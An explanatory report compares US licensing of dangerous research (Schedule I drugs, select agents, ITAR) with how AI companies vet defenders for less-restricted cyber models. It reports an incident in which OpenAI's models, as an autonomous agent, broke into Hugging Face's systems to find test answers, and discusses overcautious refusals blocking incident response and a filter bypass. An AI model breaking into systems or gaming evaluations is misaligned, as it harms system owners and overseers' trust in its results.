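# What Licensing Regimes for Dangerous Research Teach About AI Capability Exemptions

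## What is an AI capability exemption, and why compare it with a research licence?

An AI capability exemption is permission for a vetted user to do something with an AI model that the developer blocks for everyone else. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, both grant such exemptions, mostly to people who defend computer systems. Governments have run similar schemes for decades. In the United States, a scientist needs official approval to study heroin, keep live anthrax bacteria or send missile drawings abroad. The companies now face problems that licensing offices have long dealt with, such as how to check applicants and what to do when an approved person misuses the approval.

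### One task at three levels of access

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) gives an example in which a user asks for a working demonstration of a flaw in common web software, with notes on how to run it. The software's makers had already announced and fixed the flaw. Security teams build such demonstrations to confirm that a repair works, but an attacker could use the same demonstration to break into systems that lack the fix.

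GPT-5.5's default system stopped the request, warned of a possible cybersecurity risk and pointed the user to a vetting programme, Trusted Access for Cyber. In a variant where the model itself answered, it declined to write the attack and offered safer help, such as a tool to check whether a system runs the faulty version. A user OpenAI had vetted through the programme got the demonstration, along with set-up instructions and advice on protection.

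The user then asked the model to run the demonstration against a live machine at a given internet address. Under Trusted Access, the model declined and offered to help check systems that the user owned. GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version that OpenAI was previewing with defenders of critical infrastructure, complied. It wrote a tool for attacking live targets and tested it on a local practice copy.

These levels differ much more in permission than in skill. OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse less, and did not expect it to beat GPT-5.5 on every security test. Even for approved members, Trusted Access blocks password theft, the deployment of malicious software and attacks on other people's systems. OpenAI also tells members that approval does not authorise work on systems they have no right to test.

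Developers block requests with filters around the model and by training the model itself to refuse. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) gives figures that separate the two. By August 2026, OpenAI had newer models and two new access tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. On an internal set of advanced security requests, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% with every safeguard in place. Blue access, which removes the filters, raised that only to 2.0%, because the model itself still refused. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained to refuse less and offers through Red access, completed 95.0%. OpenAI built the test around the riskiest kinds of work, for which an exemption meant access to a differently trained model. The small gain from Blue therefore doesn't show much about how useful Blue is for everyday defence.

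### Dual use, and what a filter cannot see

Security work of this kind is dual use, meaning that the same knowledge or tool can be used for good or harm. Biology has the same problem. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives two examples. Makers of live vaccines must grow the pathogen they want to protect against, and the developers of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, began by isolating the parts of a snake venom that make blood pressure crash.

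To manage this, developers use safeguard classifiers, smaller AI systems that read requests or answers and block those they rate as dangerous. Anthropic trains its cybersecurity classifiers to sort requests into four groups:

- prohibited uses, such as ransomware, where attackers gain far more than defenders
- high-risk dual use, such as breaking into a network to test it
- low-risk dual use, such as scanning publicly accessible systems
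- benign uses, such as fixing known bugs

An exemption matters most for work in the high-risk group, which professional testers do every day. Their work looks like crime because it imitates crime. Anthropic says context separates the two: "who is doing the work, and under what authorization?"

A filter that sees only text has no access to that context. In OpenAI's example, the request to attack a live machine gave only an address. Judging the request required knowing who owned the machine, whether the owner had agreed to the test, and what the user meant to do with the result. The user could have typed assurances on all three points, but so could an attacker. Long conversations provide more clues than single requests, and Anthropic also looks for patterns of misuse after the fact. This helps against careless users, but Anthropic warns that skilled adversaries know how to pass off a dangerous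 task as ordinary research.

Classifiers sometimes block harmless requests and allow harmful ones, and moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a deliberate "safety margin" of requests that the company blocks even though it believes they are probably harmless. Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, had a wider margin than any earlier model. When researchers at Amazon found a way around the filter that month, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked their technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless coding requests.

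Fable 5's biology filter suggests that a better classifier cannot fully replace vetting. At launch, the filter sent almost all biology questions to a less capable model. After several weeks of retraining, Anthropic cut those diversions by about 85%, mostly on everyday questions about health, symptoms and coursework. Professional researchers gained little because requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model. Retraining helped when a question's content showed that it was harmless, but not when whether to answer depended on who was asking. Anthropic promised those users trusted access instead.

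Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) shows how the gap can hinder a defender. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, found in July 2026 that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) reported that the intruder was OpenAI's models, which were looking for the answers to tests that OpenAI staff had set them. Hugging Face's staff first tried to analyse more than 17,000 logged events with leading commercial models. The logs were full of real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked the work because they "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". The team switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download, and ran it on the company's own machines.

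Anthropic counts log analysis and incident response as benign work that its filters should allow, so such a block is an error by at least one developer's standard. Hugging Face is a single company describing its own experience, and it added that the episode was not an argument against safeguards on commercial models. But Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders were meeting high refusal rates across the leading models.

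Vetting bases part of the decision on who is asking, not just on the text of the request. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) described this approach a year before OpenAI's example. Developers would block dual-use security requests from most users but allow them from researchers whose identity they have confirmed and whose activity they can monitor. This requires a classifier that sorts requests accurately and is hard to trick, plus a system for identifying and monitoring approved users. Developers may also hesitate to open up dangerous capabilities without explicit approval from policymakers, for fear of liability. Checking a tester's identity and employer does not reveal which machine the tester will attack next, which is one reason exemptions come with monitoring and conditions.

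### Registration, licence, exemption, exclusion

Government regimes grant permission in several forms, and the names are easy to confuse. Anthrax supplies examples of three of them.

A registration is standing official approval for a person or institution to do a kind of regulated work. The US government has a list of select agents, which are pathogens and toxins that could severely threaten health or agriculture. A university laboratory that wants to keep anthrax bacteria, which are on the list, must register with the government. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, explained in its 2004 *FAQ for Select Agent Regulation (42 CFR 73)* that a registration covered only the agents, activities and locations on the certificate.

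A regulatory exemption lets a defined class of people or activities go ahead without the approval they would normally need. Suppose an unregistered hospital laboratory finds anthrax in a patient's sample. eCFR's *Exemptions for overlap select agents and toxins*, a continuously updated online copy of the regulation, exempts the laboratory as long as it destroys the bacteria or transfers them properly within seven days. The laboratory doesn't have to apply for the exemption or be vetted for it, so the protection comes from these conditions.

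An exclusion puts something outside a regime altogether. For example, the Sterne strain of anthrax lacks part of the genetic material that makes the disease deadly, and vets and doctors have used such strains as vaccines. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Select Agents and Toxins Exclusions* records that the strain has been outside the rules since February 2003, on evidence that it is at least 100,000 times less virulent than the full form. However, a laboratory that restores an excluded strain's virulence brings it back under every rule, according to the program's *FAQ*. The difference between an exclusion and an exemption can also be small. The program exempts the hospital laboratory's sample but excludes the waste from the same patient's bedside, and sets a seven-day limit in both cases.

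A licence approves one specific transaction or activity. The International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the US rules on exporting weapons and the technical data behind them, define it as a document that permits the export of a specific defence article or service (text from FindLaw). A manufacturer that wants to email missile drawings to a foreign partner needs one for that export. Stony Brook University advises its researchers that nothing on the US Munitions List, the government's list of controlled military items, may leave the country without a licence or an exemption. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs a separate set of export rules, calls its exemptions "License Exceptions".

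Despite its name, a capability exemption most resembles a registration. The user applies, the company checks the applicant, and the approval covers a range of work. Approval under Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* applies to a single organisation, as a select-agent certificate applies to named places. A security firm that wants to use the programme in services for its clients needs a further approval for each service, which is closer to a licence. AI developers also have something like exclusions. ITAR, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, excludes general scientific principles that schools and universities commonly teach, and Anthropic's benign group includes security practices that schools teach or that appear on Wikipedia.

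### Words for what goes wrong

An insider is a person who holds valid access and misuses it or passes it on. Vetting people before granting access does not stop those who were honest when checked but changed later, or those who only seemed honest. Diversion is the movement of a controlled item or capability from an approved use or user to an unapproved one. OpenAI tries to prevent it by forbidding members of Trusted Access to resell their access or build it into products for outsiders.

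Drift is a gradual change in what an exemption covers, or in who holds it, without a new decision on the risk. It may involve no bad faith. For example, a team might get approval to test its own company's network, then test a subsidiary's, then a supplier's. The select-agent rules of 2002 guarded against drift by requiring laboratories to get approval before changing their staff list, their rooms or the aims of their studies.

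Capture means that parties who gain from an exemption programme's decisions come to control them. The CDC saw a version of this risk even within a single laboratory, and recommended that the official responsible for compliance not be someone who works with the agents. An AI developer sells its model and also decides who qualifies for the less restricted version, so it has a conflict of interest from the start, whether or not that conflict has yet affected a decision.

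In an audit, someone other than the person under review checks records and conduct against the terms of an approval. Because audits depend on records, laboratories must log what they hold, and Anthropic requires most members of its programme to let it store their prompts and answers so that it can investigate misuse. Revocation is the withdrawal of access. Anthropic reserves the right to narrow or end a member's access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies. The CDC's 2004 guidance allowed the government to end a registration immediately where public safety required it, and the laboratory then had to destroy its agents or hand them over.

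### Why these three regimes

The comparison draws on the US rules for research with Schedule I drugs (those the law treats as having high potential for abuse and no accepted medical use), the select-agent programme and ITAR. Each lets approved people do work the law forbids to others. Each is old enough to have failed publicly and changed as a result. For example, the 1996 select-agent rules required laboratories to register before they transferred a listed agent, and the 2002 law extended control to anyone who possessed one. The new rules also narrowed the exemption for diagnostic laboratories, which could no longer keep a dangerous sample as a reference specimen.

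The regimes control different kinds of things. A researcher uses up a drug, and an inspector can weigh what remains. A pathogen multiplies, so a tiny theft can matter as much as a large one. ITAR covers information, which a person can copy and still possess. It also treats the release of technical data to a foreign national inside the United States as an export, known as a deemed export. An AI capability shares something with each, most obviously with technical data. The US government has already applied export controls to AI models, restricting Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, in June 2026. Anthropic had to shut out foreign nationals but could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

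Three regimes from one country are a narrow base for comparison. They share a legal system, a set of federal agencies and a habit of publishing inspection reports and court cases, and other countries may have solved the same problems differently. The public record is also lopsided. A theft leaves a case file, but there is no record of a theft that a background check deterred, or of most of the thousands of days on which approved people did approved work. The record is therefore good evidence of how a control can fail and what officials then tried, but poor evidence of how often controls fail.

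The comparison is also uneven. Governments enforce research licences with inspectors and criminal penalties, while an AI company mostly relies on a contract and the power to close an account. The AI exemption programmes are new and change within months, and most figures on them come from the companies that run them.

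## How do the three regimes decide who may do dangerous work?

Three researchers at the same American university might need permission from three different federal offices. A pharmacologist who wants to give heroin to rats applies in their own name and submits a research plan, which government scientists review. A microbiologist who wants to grow the bacteria that cause plague cannot apply alone, because the university holds the approval and the FBI checks everyone who could reach the bacteria. An engineer who wants to work on a missile part with a colleague in Norway needs approval for whatever they share with that colleague, and could need new approval to share it with another.

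### Controlled drugs: a researcher, a drug and a plan

The Controlled Substances Act, the main US drug law, sorts controlled drugs into five schedules, with the tightest rules for Schedule I. It gives the power to approve researchers to the Attorney General, who has delegated it to the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA). Under *Registration of Manufacturers, Distributors, and Dispensers of Controlled Substances*, the DEA's rules in the Code of Federal Regulations, nobody may start work that needs a registration until the DEA has issued a certificate.

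The rules treat research on Schedule I drugs as a separate activity from treating patients. A doctor whose registration covers morphine, a Schedule II drug, can also study morphine under it. The same doctor needs a second, research registration to study heroin, a Schedule I drug. The research registration costs $296 and lasts one year, while the ordinary one costs $888 and lasts three, so the yearly price is the same. The research registration covers only those Schedule I drugs for which the researcher has an approved protocol, so permission to study heroin doesn't extend to other Schedule I drugs.

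The protocol is both a research plan and a security plan. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Research protocols* lists what goes into it. The pharmacologist supplies a CV and a list of publications, explains the purpose of the study and states how much heroin it needs. The plan gives the number and species of the animals, the dose, how they will receive it, and the length and location of the study. It also explains how staff will store the drug and prevent diversion. The pharmacologist records the university's approval and any grant, and a study on people also needs approval from an ethics committee.

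The DEA leaves the scientific review to the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), the CDC's parent department. LegalFix's *Action on applications for research in Schedule I substances*, a 2019 copy of the rule on this review, gives the DEA seven days to forward the application and protocol to HHS. HHS then has 21 days to decide whether the applicant is competent and the study has merit, or 30 days if the study involves patients. An internal procedure of the FDA, the US drug regulator and also part of HHS, assigns this review to the agency's Controlled Substance Staff.

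If HHS's judgement is one of the grounds for refusing an applicant, HHS must support it with testimony and documents at the hearing, according to FindLaw's 2025 copy of the same rule. If the review runs past its deadline, the applicant gets a written notice.

For trials in people, the researcher sends the FDA the storage plan and an application to test an unapproved drug, and the FDA has to approve both. The DEA receives a certificate confirming that the application was submitted and doesn't require a separate protocol.

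Approval fixes both the amount of the drug and the scope of the study. A pharmacologist who needs more heroin for the same project writes to the DEA by registered mail. Once the postal receipt comes back, they may buy the extra amount, but may use it only after the FDA approves the request. Research that goes beyond the approved plan needs a supplemental protocol, which gets the same review as the original.

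Researchers must store their stock in a securely locked, substantially built cabinet, count it at least every two years, and keep their records for two years.

A researcher also needs authority under the law of the state where the work takes place, and some states run their own registration for research on controlled drugs. The federal government sometimes relies heavily on state vetting. Since April 2026, the DEA has had a faster registration track for companies with a state licence to grow, distribute or sell medical marijuana. It accepts the state licence as conclusive evidence of state authority and treats compliance with the state's physical-security rules as sufficient. If the state licence lapses, the federal registration stops automatically. This track covers commercial supply and does not speed up registration for researchers.

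Congress created a shortcut for some researchers in the *Halt All Lethal Trafficking of Fentanyl Act* (2025). The law's main purpose was to place chemical relatives of the opioid fentanyl permanently in Schedule I, but the Congressional Research Service's *HALT Fentanyl Act Permanently Controls Fentanyl-Related Substances* explains that its research provisions cover Schedule I drugs more generally. They apply to projects on a drug that the FDA has already cleared for trials in people, and to projects that HHS, the Defense Department or the Department of Veterans Affairs conducts or funds.

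For such a project, a researcher who already has a Schedule I or II research registration sends the government a notice and may begin work 30 days later. The notice names the drug, the amount, and the researcher's authority under state law. It also gives the grant or FDA application number, in place of the full protocol required under the older route. If the researcher has no such registration, the notice counts as an application, and the government has 45 days to register the applicant or start formal proceedings to refuse. In effect, Congress let the funder's review, or the FDA's, replace the separate HHS review of the science.

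The law also loosened the tie between one registration, one person and one address:

- An employee may work under a colleague's registration. The colleague must give the government the employee's name and job title, and accept that the employee's acts with the drug count as the colleague's own in any proceeding to suspend or revoke the registration. The government has 30 days to object.
- One registration can cover several sites if they are in the same city or county and belong to the same institution.
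- A registered researcher who adds another drug from the same schedule, or a less restricted one, does not need a new inspection.
- A scientist who already has a Schedule I research registration can keep studying a drug that the government has just moved into Schedule I, provided they apply within 90 days.

The Attorney General had six months to issue rules to put all this into practice. Students for Sensible Drug Policy's *One Year After the HALT Fentanyl Act, Scientists Are Still Waiting* (2026) reported in July 2026 that no interim rules had appeared and that members who tried the notice route were getting no help. The group campaigns for looser drug laws and lobbied for these provisions, so it is not a neutral source. But the DEA's list of notices from July to 4 December 2026 contains no title that mentions the provisions. The notice route is law, but a pharmacologist who wants a clear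 answer would probably still do better to file a protocol.

### Select agents: a laboratory and everyone who can reach the freezer

The microbiologist's university applies for the plague bacteria. Under the Public Health Security and Bioterrorism Preparedness and Response Act of 2002, the US government controls who may possess, use or transfer a select agent. Two agencies run the programme together. The CDC covers threats to people, and the Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service, part of the US Department of Agriculture (USDA), covers threats to animals and plants. A laboratory that wants an agent that threatens both people and livestock, such as anthrax bacteria, can register with either agency.

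The university submits a form that lists the agents, the rooms, the planned work and everyone who will have access. Inspectors then visit to verify the details and check that the laboratory meets the rules. At the end of 2024, 230 institutions were registered, according to the Federal Select Agent Program's annual report, 193 with the CDC as their main contact and 37 with the USDA. Universities made up 36% and state or local government laboratories 29%. The programme approved only seven new institutions in 2024, including one that had applied in 2019.

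Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Select Agents and Toxins*, a certificate lasts at most three years and covers one physical location, which can be a room, a building or a group of buildings. The university must meet the rules for every agent on the certificate, including any it does not have.

Changes still need approval in advance, and in 2024 the programme approved 960, about four for each registered institution. More than half (551) revised the description of work that a laboratory was already doing. Institutions have to keep updating their certificates as their research changes.

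The university must also appoint a Responsible Official, who has the authority to act for it and must make sure it complies. The job requires a physical presence at the laboratory, not just contact by phone or video. The official must have each registered room inspected every year and any problems corrected. Staff must also receive the numbers of government hotlines where they can raise concerns anonymously. If the official leaves, the university may keep using its agents only if it appoints a government-approved successor.

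Each person who will have access then needs individual approval, which lasts up to three years. The FBI's Bioterrorism Risk Assessment Group carries out the security risk assessment, an electronic check of records for anything that legally bars a person from select agents. Officials must refuse anyone who is barred, for example because of a serious criminal conviction or being in the country unlawfully. They may also refuse anyone whom a law enforcement or intelligence agency reasonably suspects of terrorism or of working for a foreign power, even without a conviction.

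At the end of 2024, 8,902 people had a current assessment. During the year the programme granted 4,210 approvals, including renewals and approvals for people who work at more than one institution, and barred 18 people. That is few enough people for a national database to list them all, along with the agents and the laboratories.

Access means being able to get hold of an agent, whether or not a person ever touches one, so a cleaner who could reach the freezer must have either approval or an approved escort for the whole visit. At a private university, the check on the institution and its owners also covers managers with authority over the agents or the people who use them. Public universities and government agencies are exempt from that check. An approved scientist who visits another registered laboratory can ask the government to share their approval with the host for a set period.

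Every registered institution also needs a written security plan that fits its site and the danger of its agents. Staff may not share keycards or passwords, and they must report lost keys, suspicious visitors and any sign of tampering with stock records. The institution must run a drill and review the plan every year. It must also fully audit its stored agents when it moves a collection, when a lead scientist arrives or leaves, or when something goes missing.

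Plague bacteria are in Tier 1, the group of agents with the greatest risk of deliberate misuse and the most potential for mass casualties or economic damage. The group also includes anthrax, smallpox and Ebola. In 2024, 119 institutions had registered for at least one Tier 1 agent. The executive order that called for Tier 1, reproduced by CustomsMobile, cited fears that costly, complex and poorly coordinated rules could discourage legitimate research. Creating a top tier let officials reserve the heaviest demands for a few agents.

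For Tier 1 work, the microbiologist must pass a second check, in which the university assesses their suitability before granting access and monitors them afterwards. The university writes its own procedures, but they must include a way for staff to report conditions in themselves or colleagues that could make a person unsafe or unreliable. It must also train staff to use that system.

Tier 1 agents also need stronger physical protection. Sites must have at least three barriers between the agent and the outside world, monitor at least one of them, and have alarms in any registered space that is empty. Guards or police must be able to arrive within 15 minutes, or the barriers must delay an intruder until they do. Anyone who works unescorted with smallpox needs a Top Secret clearance, and the site must have four barriers, including a perimeter fence, and security staff present at all times.

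A lead researcher may hold small amounts of some toxins without registering, such as up to 1 milligram of botulinum toxin or 1,000 milligrams of ricin. For these amounts, the supplier vets the recipient and the government checks the supplier's work. Whoever transfers the toxin must identify the recipient, record the legitimate need the recipient claims, and report anything suspicious. Officials can inspect those records without warning.

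Laboratories also regularly use the diagnostic exemption. In 2024 the programme received 1,484 reports of agents and toxins that registered and unregistered laboratories had found in samples for diagnosis or testing. In a public health emergency, the government can exempt an institution for 30 days and extend the exemption once.

The 2024 figures cover a longer list of agents than the one now in force. Three species of *Brucella*, bacteria that infect livestock and people, were the agents CDC-registered laboratories most often held that year. By August 2026 they were no longer on the lists of agents that threaten human health. The programme may be smaller now, since a laboratory that held only *Brucella* has no reason to stay in it.

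### Weapons technology: each transfer to a foreign person

The engineer first has to find out whether the missile part is on the US Munitions List. The Arms Export Control Act authorizes the list, and the State Department's Directorate of Defense Trade Controls administers it under ITAR. PolicyRisk, a website on US policy, describes 21 categories, from firearms to spacecraft and military electronics. Many goods with both civilian and military uses fall under the Commerce Department's separate export rules. Exporters usually classify their own products, but can ask the Directorate for a ruling when they are unsure.

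The list covers technical data as well as hardware. Technical data is the information needed to design, build, operate, repair or modify a listed item, such as drawings or instructions. According to CustomsMobile's copy of the definition, defence articles also include models and mock-ups that reveal such data, and unfinished castings already recognisable as parts of a weapon. Technical data excludes basic marketing information and general descriptions of a system, according to CustomsMobile.

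Florida International University's *Controlled Information & Fundamental Research* warns researchers that the deemed-export rule also applies on campus. Showing a drawing to a foreign graduate student could need the same permission as emailing it to Norway. Students on temporary visas count as foreign persons under the rules, but permanent residents do not.

ITAR also requires registration, but its registration does much less than those of the other two regimes. Anyone in the business of making or exporting defence articles, or of providing defence services, must register with the Directorate and renew each year, even a manufacturer that never exports. Registration identifies these businesses to the government and is normally required before a company can get a licence, but it gives no right to export. People who produce only unclassified technical data or build things solely for research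 are exempt, so some university laboratories have no reason to register until they need a licence.

State Department officials, who often consult the Defense Department, make the real decision when they review the licence application. It identifies the item or data, the foreign recipient and the intended use, and they judge whether that transfer is acceptable on foreign policy and security grounds. The destination can determine the outcome, because ITAR sets a general policy of refusing arms exports to certain countries, including China and Iran.

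A long collaboration would need many separate licences, so ITAR also provides for technical assistance agreements. These are contracts under which an American party gives a foreign one technical data or a defence service, such as training. The Directorate must approve the agreement before the help begins. If the engineer and the Norwegian colleague plan to work together for two years, one agreement could cover all the exchanges within its stated scope. Granting the right to manufacture the part would require a different kind of agreement.

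One regulatory exemption covers many exports to Canada, and another, in force since 2024, covers much defence trade with approved organisations in Britain and Australia. Universities have a conditional exemption for their own staff, which UT Martin, a public university in Tennessee, lists as the "Employment Exclusion (ITAR only)". It lets a university share unclassified technical data with a foreign employee who works full time, lives in the United States throughout the job and does not come from a country under an arms embargo. The university must also tell the employee in writing not to pass the data to other foreign persons. A Norwegian staff scientist could qualify, but a Norwegian student who is not a regular full-time employee would not.

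The fundamental-research exclusion exempts much university engineering from the system altogether. According to the University of Mississippi, ITAR does this indirectly, by excluding public-domain information from its definition of technical data. ITAR's definition of public domain, given in CustomsMobile's *Public domain*, includes anything the public can find in bookshops, libraries and patent offices, or hear at an open conference. Stony Brook University notes that it also covers fundamental research at accredited American universities when scientists would ordinarily publish the results and share them widely. A company laboratory that ran the same experiment could not rely on this clause.

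Oklahoma State University traces the idea to National Security Decision Directive 189, a presidential policy that contrasts fundamental research with proprietary research and industrial development. The distinction depends on what happens to the results, so a contract can change a project's legal status. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory applies the exclusion only where researchers intend to publish and have accepted no limits on publication or on the nationality of the team. If a defence company offers to fund the engineer's work but requires approval of each paper before publication, or an all-American team, a university that signs can lose the exclusion for work it could otherwise have shared with anyone.

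The exclusion covers what researchers learn, but not the equipment they use or the services they provide. In an example from the University of Mississippi, a lead scientist whose contract does not restrict publication or access still needs a licence to send controlled equipment to a foreign collaborator. Training foreign nationals on a defence article is also controlled, even inside the United States.

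### What each approval covers

| | Schedule I research | Select agents | ITAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the approval covers | A researcher at a registered location, using named drugs under an approved plan | An institution's location, with named agents and activities, plus each person with access | A particular transfer or agreement, with a named foreign recipient |
| Who decides | DEA, with HHS judging the applicant and the science | CDC or USDA, after an FBI check on individuals | State Department, often after consulting the Defense Department |
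| Which law allows it | Controlled Substances Act | Public Health Security and Bioterrorism Preparedness and Response Act of 2002 | Arms Export Control Act |
| Renewal | Every year | At least every three years | Registration every year; licences and agreements have their own terms |

Only the drug regime includes a general judgement on whether the research is worth doing. Select-agent officials review the safety and security of the planned work, and require separate approval for a short list of restricted experiments, such as making an agent resistant to a drug that doctors use against it. A weapons licence depends mainly on the item, the recipient and the use, and the engineer's scientific record hardly matters.

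The regimes also differ in how they handle a new colleague. Under the 2025 drug law, a registered researcher can take responsibility for an employee unless the government objects. A new member of the plague laboratory must wait for an FBI check, regardless of the microbiologist's opinion of them. In the engineer's laboratory, a new American colleague needs no federal check to see unclassified drawings, but a foreign colleague may need a licence.

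Each regime leaves some of the vetting to the institution that wants the work done. The pharmacologist's university has to approve the study, and the microbiologist's university designs its own suitability checks for Tier 1. ITAR relies on the institution most. The engineer's university decides whether a project falls under the fundamental research exclusion, and if it concludes that the project does, the work can go ahead without a licensing officer seeing it.

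## How do AI companies grant exemptions now?

Each AI company blocks certain requests under its own usage policy and decides for itself whom to exempt. No statute created these programmes. Anthropic and OpenAI publish their exemption rules and revise them often. Anthropic rebuilt its programme in October 2026, and OpenAI added a new level of approval in November. At the end of September, Google started giving selected defenders its newest model without cyber guardrails.

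### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program had one level of access until October and now has three. Every tier covers Opus and Sonnet models from version 5.5 onwards, as well as the Mythos models, the company's strongest for cybersecurity and biology research. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes the Mythos models as available to vetted organisations. Approval can therefore give access to a model that the general public cannot buy, as well as relax the filters on publicly available models.

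Any customer can use Claude without approval for everyday work, such as reviewing code, fixing known flaws or sorting security alerts. The tiers are for work that the filters tend to block, such as writing an exploit (a working attack on a software flaw).

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work it unlocks | Responding to break-ins, analysing malicious software, confirming that a flaw is real | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits, building attack tools | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids, and research into the most severe techniques |
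| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals on any paid plan | Organisations on Enterprise or API plans | Organisations on Enterprise or API plans |
| Approved users | No default limit; an individual's approval covers only that person | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |

The security controls get stricter with each tier. A Defense applicant must state that its staff sign in with more than one proof of identity, and that it replaces its API keys, the passwords that programs use to reach the model, at least every seven days. From 15 December 2026, the sign-in method must also resist phishing, and long-lived keys will no longer work.

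Red Team applicants must use phishing-resistant sign-in, company accounts and company-controlled devices, limit outgoing network traffic, and run background checks on staff. Specialized Access also requires a single company-wide sign-in system and centrally managed devices with malware protection.

Applicants attest to these controls, whereas inspectors visit a select-agent laboratory before it can register. Anthropic can enforce some of the controls through its own software, which keeps access off until settings such as those for API keys are correct. It cannot verify in the same way that a firm ran its background checks.

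The evidence required depends on the kind of applicant. A company with its own red team, meaning staff who imitate attackers to test its defences, must show that it runs a serious security programme. As proof, it can submit a current certificate for a recognised security standard, the cybersecurity section of its annual report, or evidence of a scheme that has paid outsiders to report flaws for at least 12 months. It names the team and its leader, gives a rough headcount, and confirms that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. It also needs proof of skill, such as professional certificates, published research or a redacted test report. Government red teams supply the same details about the team and its tests, but need not document a wider security programme.

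For Specialized Access, an organisation must show that it has authority to test critical systems and explain what it cannot do under Red Team Access. Running a power grid does not qualify an organisation by itself, and Anthropic expects most infrastructure operators to need only Defense Access. Anthropic reviews every Specialized application "in collaboration with the US government". The programme's rules do not name the agency involved or give it a veto, so outsiders cannot easily judge how much the government influences these decisions.

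Every tier prohibits mass destruction of data or devices, attacks that knock a service offline, damage in the physical world, extortion and election interference. Anthropic also bars requests from users who state a malicious intent, but this rule does not catch users who hide it. Approved members may still be refused work that their tier allows, because Anthropic is still adjusting the filters. Approval for cyber work does not change the filters on biology.

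### A small testing firm applies

Suppose local businesses pay a firm of six penetration testers to break into their networks and report the weak points. The firm needs Red Team Access because it does exploit work. Team customers can get only Defense Access, so if the firm has a Team plan, it first has to move to an Enterprise plan or a Claude Console account, which gives access to the API.

A firm applies as a business through Anthropic's Verification Portal and submits one application for everyone. An administrator signs in with an email address on the firm's own domain and gives the firm's legal name, address and registration number. The administrator also needs a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie.

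Next comes proof that the firm does this work. An established testing firm needs only one of the following, in its own name:

- a recent credit for finding a flaw in the CVE list, the public catalogue of known software flaws
- authority to assign entries in that catalogue
- full membership of FIRST, an international association of incident-response teams
- a testing accreditation such as CREST

The six-person firm has none of these. One tester earned a CVE credit, but personally rather than for the firm. Anthropic has a separate route for this situation, and the firm must meet all four of its requirements. The firm must have been a registered business for at least a year and have public information about its testing services. At least two testers must hold certificates in offensive security, such as the OSCP. The firm must also supply a redacted contract, test report or client reference from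 the last 12 months.

Anthropic prefers evidence that it can check independently, such as a certification directory. It usually doesn't accept a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot, but a firm can use its own website to describe its services. The administrator then attests to the Red Team security controls, accepts the terms and submits the application. Nobody can edit or withdraw it afterwards.

Anthropic aims to decide on Red Team access within two weeks, but in the autumn its reviews were taking longer. If the firm already qualifies for Defense Access, it gets that tier while it waits. If Anthropic turns it down, the firm can apply again after seven days, ideally with better evidence.

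After approval, the administrator still has to use the Console to set up a workspace, a separate area with its own members and settings, because Anthropic doesn't allow the exemption in the default one. The administrator then adds the testers, turns off API keys for that workspace and switches access on. Administrators count towards the limit of 75 users, and a company that exceeds it loses access in all its workspaces until it is back within the limit.

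If the firm hires a seventh tester, the administrator can add them without asking Anthropic, as long as the tester joins the team named in the application and meets the same security requirements. A new member of a select-agent laboratory would have to wait for an FBI background check.

The testers can now use the exemption, but not yet for their clients. The approval covers security work on the firm's own systems and the testers' independent research, such as looking for flaws through a company's public bug bounty program. The firm makes its money testing clients' networks, so it needs a second approval, for what Anthropic calls external use.

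The firm registers its testing as a managed service. It explains how the service runs, who operates the model and what clients receive, and it names a security contact and a company officer who signs off. The testers must do the prompting themselves. Clients may receive only finished reports that the staff have reviewed, never the model's raw output. This review takes about a week. If the firm uses its access on a client's network before Anthropic approves the service, it breaks the programme's terms and can lose its place.

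Once Anthropic approves the service, the firm can start work for clients. Anthropic does not approve each client or target, so the firm must make sure that the person who signs the contract has the right to order an attack on the target network. Each ITAR licence, by contrast, names the foreign recipient.

The firm would have to apply again to expand its work. Software that tests clients' networks by attacking them automatically would not qualify, because Anthropic accepts applications for products only if they do defensive work and give customers no control over the model. If a power company hired the firm to attack the systems that run the grid, the firm would need Specialized Access, which requires the joint review with the US government.

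### OpenAI's Daybreak

OpenAI's two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, also separate defensive work from attack testing. Under OpenAI's rules at the end of November 2026, Blue reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and earlier general-purpose models. On GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2 models, however, most Blue members get the same safeguards as unvetted customers. Red reduces refusals on all of these models and gives access to the specialised cyber models.

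A Blue user whose organisation also holds Red approval gets reduced refusals on Astra and the GPT-6.1 models, but not on GPT-6.2. In November, OpenAI was working to extend reduced refusals on Astra to Blue customers generally. For now, most Blue members who want fewer refusals have to use a weaker model than the best one OpenAI sells to the public.

Individuals can apply only for Blue, although OpenAI has let a few into Red as exceptions. An applicant must be at least 18, have an eligible paid plan, pass an identity check and own a physical security key, a small device that proves who is signing in. Meeting these requirements does not guarantee approval. The account loses password sign-in and ordinary email recovery, so a member who loses every key and recovery code may lose the account permanently. Anthropic offers independent researchers more, since its Defense tier covers its Mythos models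 and the newest Opus and Sonnet models.

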